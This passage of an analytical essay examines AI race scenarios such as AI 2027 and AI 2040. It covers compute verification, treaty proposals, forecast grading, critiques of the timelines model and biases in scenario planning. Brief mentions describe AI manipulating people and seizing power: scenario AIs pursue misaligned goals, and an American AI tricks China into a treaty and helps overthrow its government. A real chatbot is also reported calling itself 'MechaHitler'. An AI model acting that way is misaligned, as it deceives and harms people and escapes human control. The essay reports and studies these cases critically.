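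The AI Futures Project calls the final principle *mutually assured compute destruction*. For example, two countries might each have 100 units of compute when they sign a deal and 1,000 units six years later. If one breaks the deal, each uses kill switches to destroy the other's 900 new units, so both return to 100 and breaking the deal gains little. Unlike MAIM, which relies on the threat of sabotage between rivals, this arrangement is part of the agreement, so each country knows in advance what it would lose.

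Kill switches can't erase knowledge of algorithms, though. If the deal collapsed in 2035, the two countries would race with 2029 chips and 2035 algorithms, and a race that once needed 1,000 units of compute might by then need only 100. The AI Futures Project tries to limit this problem by having companies improve AI mainly with more compute, which countries can destroy, rather than with new algorithms.

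### Checking that both sides comply

Compute is the obvious thing to inspect because advanced AI needs a lot of it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes two ways to use compute for verification. Governments can control where chips go, or change the chips so that they limit or report their own use.

Inspectors could start with simple methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests sending them to data centres to count chips and install cameras, so they would notice if anyone moved chips elsewhere. Chips that report their own location would reduce the need for visits, but both sides would first have to trust the reporting system.

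Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices called network taps on every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. The taps record a *hash* of the data, a short code that changes if the data is altered. An auditor can later pick a recorded hash and demand the original data. The operator can't substitute something harmless because the hash wouldn't match. A secure facility then examines the data, so the auditor doesn't have to see all of the operator's secrets.

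Network taps should be cheap at the boundary of a data centre, where traffic is fairly light. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that they would add less than 0.01% to the upfront cost, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Tapping the much heavier traffic between the chips inside would be harder. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot system that repeats a data centre's calculations to check them. The pilot uses one rack of Nvidia chips, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, while the largest data centres have thousands.

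*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that countries don't have to wait for this technology, because they could give auditors full access to the major AI companies now. A week before it was published, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support work on the tools needed to pace automated AI research, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

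Full access would answer many technical questions, but it would create the problem Vaynman and Volpe describe, in which inspectors who see enough to be sure also see military and commercial secrets. Plan A partly avoids this because inspectors can't expose training methods that companies have already published. But military uses would remain secret, as would the work in the data centres that serve customers.

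### Cheating and collapse

Network taps can't monitor a data centre that inspectors don't know about. In *AI 2040*, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, equal to about 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. That is too little for rapid progress if AI improves mainly through compute.

The result depends heavily on how many chips a government can hide. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising the same interview with Kokotajlo, say that countries could declare about 99% of compute. The undeclared 1% of 200 million chips would be two million, enough for four projects of the size in the story. One country probably wouldn't control all of them, but half would make its covert project twice as large as the one in the story. A more efficient algorithm would also help a covert project, and under Plan A open companies would publish it.

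The AI Futures Project acknowledges this weakness. In *Additional research for Plan A*, it says that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing and that it remains substantially uncertain. *Five counterintuitive insights* rates the breakdown of the deal as a bigger and more neglected risk than a covert project.

A deal can also break down while the monitoring equipment works. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Plan A's own list of possible failures includes such cases. Regulators defer to the companies they oversee, officials approve AIs because they want to believe they have succeeded, or a leader openly races ahead and dares the others to stop him. The threat to destroy compute would deter the leader who races ahead, but not officials who sincerely believe a dangerous AI is safe. Those officials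 would be making much the same mistake as the committee in *AI 2027*'s race ending, and other countries might make it with them.

### A stricter agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants countries to stop AI development well before the level that Plan A allows. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is based on the judgement that AI powerful enough to disempower humanity couldn't be trusted if it were built with current training methods. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, describes a treaty that would ban large training runs, restrict research and set up an international body to monitor AI development.

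An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, rejects merely preparing to stop later, arguing that the situation is already out of control. In its notes on *Article IX*, which covers enforcing the limits on research, it suggests that countries might extend crimes against humanity to include researchers deliberately trying to build superintelligence. It relies on a strong central authority, while the later draft leaves most of the checking to the United States, China and their intelligence services. The later approach is more realistic for two governments that wouldn't trust an outside body with their secrets.

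MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagree most about research. Plan A would publish it so that everyone can look for dangers, while MIRI would restrict it so that nobody discovers how to build superintelligence with few chips. If such a method exists, publishing it could be fatal. But keeping it secret wouldn't necessarily help, because American and Chinese officials who monitored each other's research would both know the method and could use it covertly. Restrictions would also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether an AI was safe.

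They also differ about compute. In Plan A the world keeps building data centres, so 100,000 hidden chips would give a government little advantage over everyone else. The same chips could matter much more in a world that had dismantled its AI industry. But a hidden superintelligence in that world would have few robots or factories to use, and other countries would probably notice if it started to build them. The AI Futures Project includes a stricter option, Plan S, among its alternatives and accepts that it might be better than Plan A.

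### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

Semafor's *View* compares Plan A to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics, personal interest and greed. When Semafor asked Kokotajlo whether a more optimistic message might be a better sales pitch, he said the goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hoped others would write a more compelling plan. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the story deliberately has America make only good choices while other countries follow their own interests. It also presents the plan as a minimum standard, so anyone who proposes a different policy should be able to say where it leads and whether that outcome would be at least as good. This is a fair demand, but it doesn't make Plan A more likely to happen.

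In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of the AI Futures Project argues that trying to follow the plan would not achieve the project's own aims. One serious gap is that the plan has no clear procedure for joint decisions. For example, American scientists might conclude in 2036 that it is safe to raise the limit on AI, while Chinese scientists disagree. The limit could stay for decades if either country has a veto, but if neither does, it lasts only until one government loses patience. Kokotajlo doesn't want a single global regulator to settle such disputes. The threat of losing compute would give both governments a reason to compromise, but they would still have no clear procedure for doing so.

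The concessions may be an even bigger obstacle. Washington would have to let Chinese companies catch up, publish the research behind its lead and give Beijing the means to destroy American data centres. In 2026 it was doing nearly the opposite, tightening its chip rules and accusing Chinese companies of copying. The AI Futures Project replies that the winner of a race probably wouldn't have much of a lead or use it to slow down, so the United States would be giving up less than it thinks. American officials who have read *AI 2027* may not be convinced, because in its slowdown ending the United States loses its lead, regains it and ends up in charge of the world.

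Fist, Khan and colleagues take a middle position in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They aren't sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they want the United States to develop verification technology and prepare for diplomacy in case it becomes necessary. They also want the country to extend its lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. A longer lead would give Washington more to offer Beijing, but in *AI 2027* the president turns down China's best offer because he is winning.

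## How well such scenarios have predicted, and whether the method helps

Nobody can check the endings of race scenarios yet, but the first twenty months of *AI 2027* have passed. The table compares some of its predictions for specific dates with what had happened by early December 2026.

| | *AI 2027* | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | Change large amounts of code by themselves in 2025 and speed up the leader's research in early 2026 | Useful in 2025 and extremely popular by early 2026 |
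| Spending | The world's working AI hardware costs $1 trillion in 2026 | Four American companies announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026 |
| Leader's annualised revenue | $18 billion by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Other American companies | 3–9 months behind the leader | 0–2 months behind at the start of 2026 |
| Chinese government | Starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 | No sign of this |
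| US government | The Pentagon quietly expands its contracts in late 2026 | Restricted foreign access to one model, asked companies to pause code-breaking research and agreed to AI talks with China |
| Public mood | 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026 | Concern in the survey the authors track had not risen by August |

One spending figure covers a stock of hardware and the other covers one year's budgets, so comparing them shows only that the scenario got the order of magnitude right.

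The clearest failed prediction concerns China. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that "China Wakes Up", the chapter set in mid-2026, had not come true. They aren't China experts, but thought they would have heard if Beijing had merged the country's AI projects. They also doubted that American companies were as secure as the chapter makes OpenBrain, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could yet protect itself against current AI agents.

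This miss matters more than its single row in the table suggests, because the Chinese push was the first major event that required predicting that a government would change its mind. The predictions about coding and revenue mostly extended existing trends. Washington has also acted differently from the scenario, intervening earlier and sometimes to restrain companies. Two governments are a tiny sample, but the later plot depends almost entirely on decisions like these, including a theft, a rejected treaty and a committee vote.

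Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, is often cited in his favour. *AI 2027* points out that the earlier scenario predicted step-by-step AI reasoning and $100 million training runs more than a year before ChatGPT. It also predicted that AI propaganda would be more effective than it has been. His record is a good reason to read him, but people pay attention to *AI 2027* because the earlier scenario did well. If fifty people had written scenarios in 2021, the best one would probably look impressive even if all fifty had been guessing.

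### The authors' own grades

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) turns each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. For example, the scenario had companies worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after its publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, so the pace was about a third.

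The group put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace, but that figure depends on the averaging method. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which grew mostly on schedule. The group preferred the less flattering method of averaging across categories, which gives 58–66%, because it cared more about what AI could do than about how many chips companies had.

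The scenario overestimated progress in test scores and slightly underestimated revenue. It expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI on fixing real software problems, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Forecasters in the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* made the same two mistakes. They expected 88% on the same test by the end of the year, when the true figure was 81%, and underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. In 2025, at least, disappointing test scores were a poor guide to whether customers would pay.

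AI's speedup of AI software research, the item that matters most to the plot, grew at only about 17% of the predicted pace. The group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began, and its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for that spring.

AI Futures Project judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on track, but some were easy. The one about training models to follow a written specification, for instance, was already true at publication. A harder prediction was that AIs in normal use would no longer misbehave as badly as Microsoft's Bing chatbot had in 2023. Then xAI's Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler". The group called this a potential counterexample but was unsure how much it should count, because users had partly prompted the behaviour; an outside grader might have been stricter.

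By August 2026 the estimated pace had risen to 70–90%. Some of that rise may have come from Lifland and colleagues dropping the old benchmark and compute predictions from the test. The benchmark predictions had done badly, so removing them would raise the average even if AI had not sped up. The group said its biggest error was in predicting public concern about AI, but wondered whether it had chosen the wrong survey, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier.

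### Why 2027, and how the dates moved

AI 2027 set AGI in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication his median had slipped to 2028, and 2027 was only his most likely single year. For example, suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance of AGI before 2027, 25% in 2027, 18% in 2028 and 47% later or never. The most likely year, or *mode*, is 2027, but the median is 2028, when the total first passes 50%.

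When Kokotajlo's median forecast moved later, the team considered setting the story a year later too, but decided that this would take a lot of work and change none of the lessons. *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four in five plausible futures would be slower.

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that they had exaggerated the change by comparing the mode of his old forecast with the median of a new one. His median had still moved by more than two years. The table shows medians for AGI and for full coding automation, the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI.

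| Forecast made | AGI: Kokotajlo | AGI: Lifland | Coding: Kokotajlo | Coding: Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In July 2025, Lifland moved his forecast dates later after correcting errors in the team's model and after a METR trial found that programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI. In November, a new model led him to move them later again.

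AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists several reasons why the dates moved earlier in April 2026. One was that Kokotajlo now thought METR's *time horizon* was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. The time horizon is the length of the tasks that an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take people. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the time horizon needed for full coding automation from three years to one. At a doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

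For August the team added a simpler method. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that full automation would require a speed-up of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so Lifland and colleagues arrive at May 2028. If the gain doubled every 3.6 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys imply, the date would be around November 2027.

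Kokotajlo was struck that methods based on time horizons, coding speed and revenue all gave similar dates. That agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they admit they may have leaned towards their existing views. Less than three months later, METR's findings at Anthropic surprised them anyway. In November Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028. Their forecasts since August assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so they aren't strictly comparable with earlier ones.

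This team's forecasts swung by two years or more within twenty months, which shows the uncertainty better than any single median does. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that coding would be fully automated before June 2027 and a 10% chance that this would happen after October 2070. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and the team published its reasons each time.

### The dispute over the timelines model

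*AI 2027* came with a computer model that forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal reviewed the code and published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*.

The main target of the criticism was a curve for METR's time horizon. It started at 15 minutes in 2025 and took 4.5 months to double, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times of 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on add up to 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon would reach infinity in 45 months even if it started at a nanosecond. The forecasters gave this kind of curve a lot of weight but did not allow for any uncertainty about the 10%.

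titotal also showed how little the data could settle. Two curves fitted METR's 11 data points about equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030 and the other predicted a time horizon of only a few months by then. Other problems were plain mistakes. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI progress had sped up by about two thirds since 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools added only 3–30%. A second version of the model appeared to use a curve fitted to scores on a research test, but the code actually used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland said the fitted curve had informed those choices.

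AI Futures Project disagrees with most of the criticism in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, but acknowledges several errors. It paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Fixing one bug that titotal found pushed the median forecast for a superhuman coder back nine months. All the corrections together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's inputs, and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

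The team still defends a curve that reaches infinity. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so an AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. This is a reasonable argument that the curve must shoot upwards eventually, but not that it will do so within 45 months.

A graph that the team had shared widely turned out not to come from its model, so the team's later grading of its forecast depended on which of the two counted as the prediction. AI's coding time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace in a typical model run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the published graph.

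The two sides also disagree about how people should use such models. titotal thinks nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little support, and recommends plans that would work under many futures. AI Futures Project replies that the alternative is pure intuition, and that people can't avoid making some guess. Someone who starts law school, for example, is betting that AGI won't arrive before the degree pays off.

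titotal is right about how much the model could support. If correcting errors moves its median by 27 months, it can't distinguish 2027 from 2029. But the scenario's date originally came from Kokotajlo's own judgement, and the team used the timelines model mostly as a check. The errors therefore do less damage to the scenario than they seem to, but the model also provides less support for it than many readers assumed.

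### Why a detailed story feels likely

Even a scenario with a well-chosen date is unlikely to come true in detail, because each added step lowers the odds. If ten steps each have an 80% chance, the whole story has about an 11% chance. Some details are much less likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that the team forced itself to choose one specific goal for the scenario's misaligned AIs, though it gave that goal perhaps a 10–20% chance. Adding a detail with a 15% chance to the ten steps would cut the total from 11% to 1.6%.

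People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a broader event that includes it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this in July 1982 at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, with 115 participants who were mostly professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended that year. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is one of the ways the first could happen. But the average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of extreme answers) was 0.47% for an invasion followed by a suspension and 0.14% for a suspension alone.

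The invasion gave the second group of analysts a reason for the break in relations. Some analysts in the first group may not have thought of any plausible cause, so perhaps their estimate was too low, rather than the second group's too high. If so, a scenario can correct a failure of imagination. But it can just as easily mislead, and readers can't tell from their own reaction which it has done. A war over Taiwan may seem more likely after a chapter about stolen model weights because the chapter revealed a real danger or because it is a good story.

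Working through several scenarios doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to imagine in increasing detail how Canada might break up. In one scenario, Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario and Alberta considers joining the United States. According to Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open*, the exercise made the experts less accurate because it led them to raise their probabilities for events that didn't happen.

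The effect was strongest among specialists whom Tetlock called foxes, people who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory. Hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory, tended to dismiss odd possibilities, which helped them in this case. For example, suppose an expert gives Canada a 10% chance of breaking up, then imagines five separate ways it could happen and gives each a 5% chance. These add up to 25%, even though the expert has learned nothing new about Canada.

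Open-mindedness has advantages too. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that when events surprised them, foxes changed their probabilities by about 59% of the amount that the rules of probability required, and hedgehogs by 19%. If the evidence should have moved someone from 30% to 50%, a typical fox would have gone to about 42% and a hedgehog to 34%. The AI 2027 team's frequent revisions look more like a fox's. But the scenario exercise most misled people who knew a subject well and enjoyed exploring unusual possibilities, and that describes most writers of AI scenarios.

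As a simple precaution, a reader could estimate the chance of a broad outcome, such as a US-China war before 2032, both before and after reading the scenario. If the estimate rises, the reader should be able to name the fact or argument that raised it.

### Role-play against game theory

Role-play has a better record than scenario writing in at least one kind of prediction. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) described six real conflicts to people who didn't recognise them and asked what the parties had decided. Game theorists made predictions, and some students used their own judgement to choose from a list of possible decisions. Other students acted out the conflict as the parties, and Green counted their decision as a forecast. The role-players were right 64% of the time, compared with 37% for the game theorists and 28% for the students using their own judgement.

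Critics suggested that the conflicts might not suit game theory. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore combined five of the original six with three new ones of types that game theorists had chosen to study. One was a 1975 dispute in which Syria was filling a reservoir on the Euphrates, Iraq was threatening to bomb the dam, and both armies were massing on the border.

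| Method | Forecasts | Correct, eight conflicts | Correct, Iraq-Syria dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 28% | 33% |
| Students' own judgement | 354 | 31% | 51% |
| Game theorists | 101 | 31% | 75% |
| Students in role-play | 105 | 62% | 90% |

Game theorists with at least five years' experience did no better than newer ones. Green also combined the role-plays for each conflict into a single forecast, and these forecasts were right in seven of the eight cases. Before hearing the results, 77 people with an interest in conflicts had expected the game theorists to do best, and their median guess was that the game theorists would be right 50% of the time.

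Role-play predicted better than the game theorists in all eight conflicts, though eight is a small sample. Its accuracy also varied widely, and it was right only 29% of the time about a protest by Dutch artists. Payoff tables for a US-China race help show why both governments might speed up, but these results give little reason to trust game theorists to predict what either will do on a particular day.

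The results are also encouraging for AI tabletop exercises in at least one respect. Students played the union leaders and Iraqi generals, so a game may not need real officials to be informative. But the conflicts had already happened, and the students received accurate descriptions of what each side wanted. In an AI exercise, the designers have to invent what the AI can do and what Beijing knows about it. Green's role-players also had opponents who could respond to them. Nobody plays China in RAND's crisis meetings, so they lack the interaction that distinguishes his method.

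A fairer test would use a decision only a few months away, such as whether Beijing will accept an American definition of a serious AI incident. Ten groups could play it out separately and publish their results before Beijing decides. After a few dozen such tests, people would have some idea of how much to trust the method for disputes over AI, though not for a crisis over superintelligence.

People may still ignore good predictions. Green describes how executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, acted out how their competitors would behave in a new market. They ignored the result because it contradicted their beliefs, but it turned out to be right, and ignoring it cost the company money.

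### Can a race story cause a race?

Widely read scenarios could also help cause the race they predict. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks. If such scenarios convince enough officials that the other side will race, those officials may start racing too, and what began as a guess would then look like foresight.

In the stag hunt with a threshold of two thirds, the United States should be careful only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that China will be careful too. A scenario that lowers an official's estimate of that chance from 70% to 60% would therefore change the best choice from care to racing. But the same scenario might also convince the official that a mutual race would be much more dangerous than it had seemed. If that lowered the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1, the threshold would fall to one half, and an official at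 60% would still choose care. *AI 2027* makes both points, so its effect depends on which one readers remember.

*AI 2027*'s authors reply that the scenario is a prediction and "not a recommendation or exhortation", and that people need to see a danger in order to avoid it. They have since published *AI 2040*, which describes a way out. The race story was also common in Washington years before *AI 2027*, so they can't have started it. These are good answers, but the authors' intentions don't determine how others use the story. A reader in Beijing might pay most attention to the hopeful "slowdown" ending, in which American AI tricks China into a bad treaty and helps overthrow its government, and find as much reason to race there as in the other ending.

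Nobody has shown how large the effect is in either direction. The risk comes partly from having only one famous scenario, so the best remedy is probably to write more of them, including some in which China never races or both governments lose interest.

### What if the premise is wrong?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the race has a finish line. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will transform the world over decades, as electricity did. After researchers invent a better method, companies have to turn it into useful products and organisations have to change how they work, which they do slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took about forty years to reorganise around electric power. If AI spreads at anything like that speed, a six-month lead is worth little, and governments are wrong to prepare for one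 decisive moment.

The argument is weakest for AI research, because AI companies can use their models the day training ends, without waiting for hospitals or armies to adopt them. METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled, which suggests that this already matters. But faster research doesn't remove the later delays in building factories and retraining armies.

Later in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an essay with several *AI 2027* authors, in which they agreed that AI would remain a normal technology while it fell well short of AGI, and that a strong form of AGI wouldn't be normal if it arrived and came into use soon. Much of their disagreement is about when such an AI will arrive and how quickly people will put it to work, which makes it easier to test. The evidence from 2026 supports *AI 2027* on the speed of research but is much less conclusive about how fast AI will spread. The most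 important question for a race is whether such AI would quickly change the balance of military power. Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about that if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 and the balance looks much the same in 2030.
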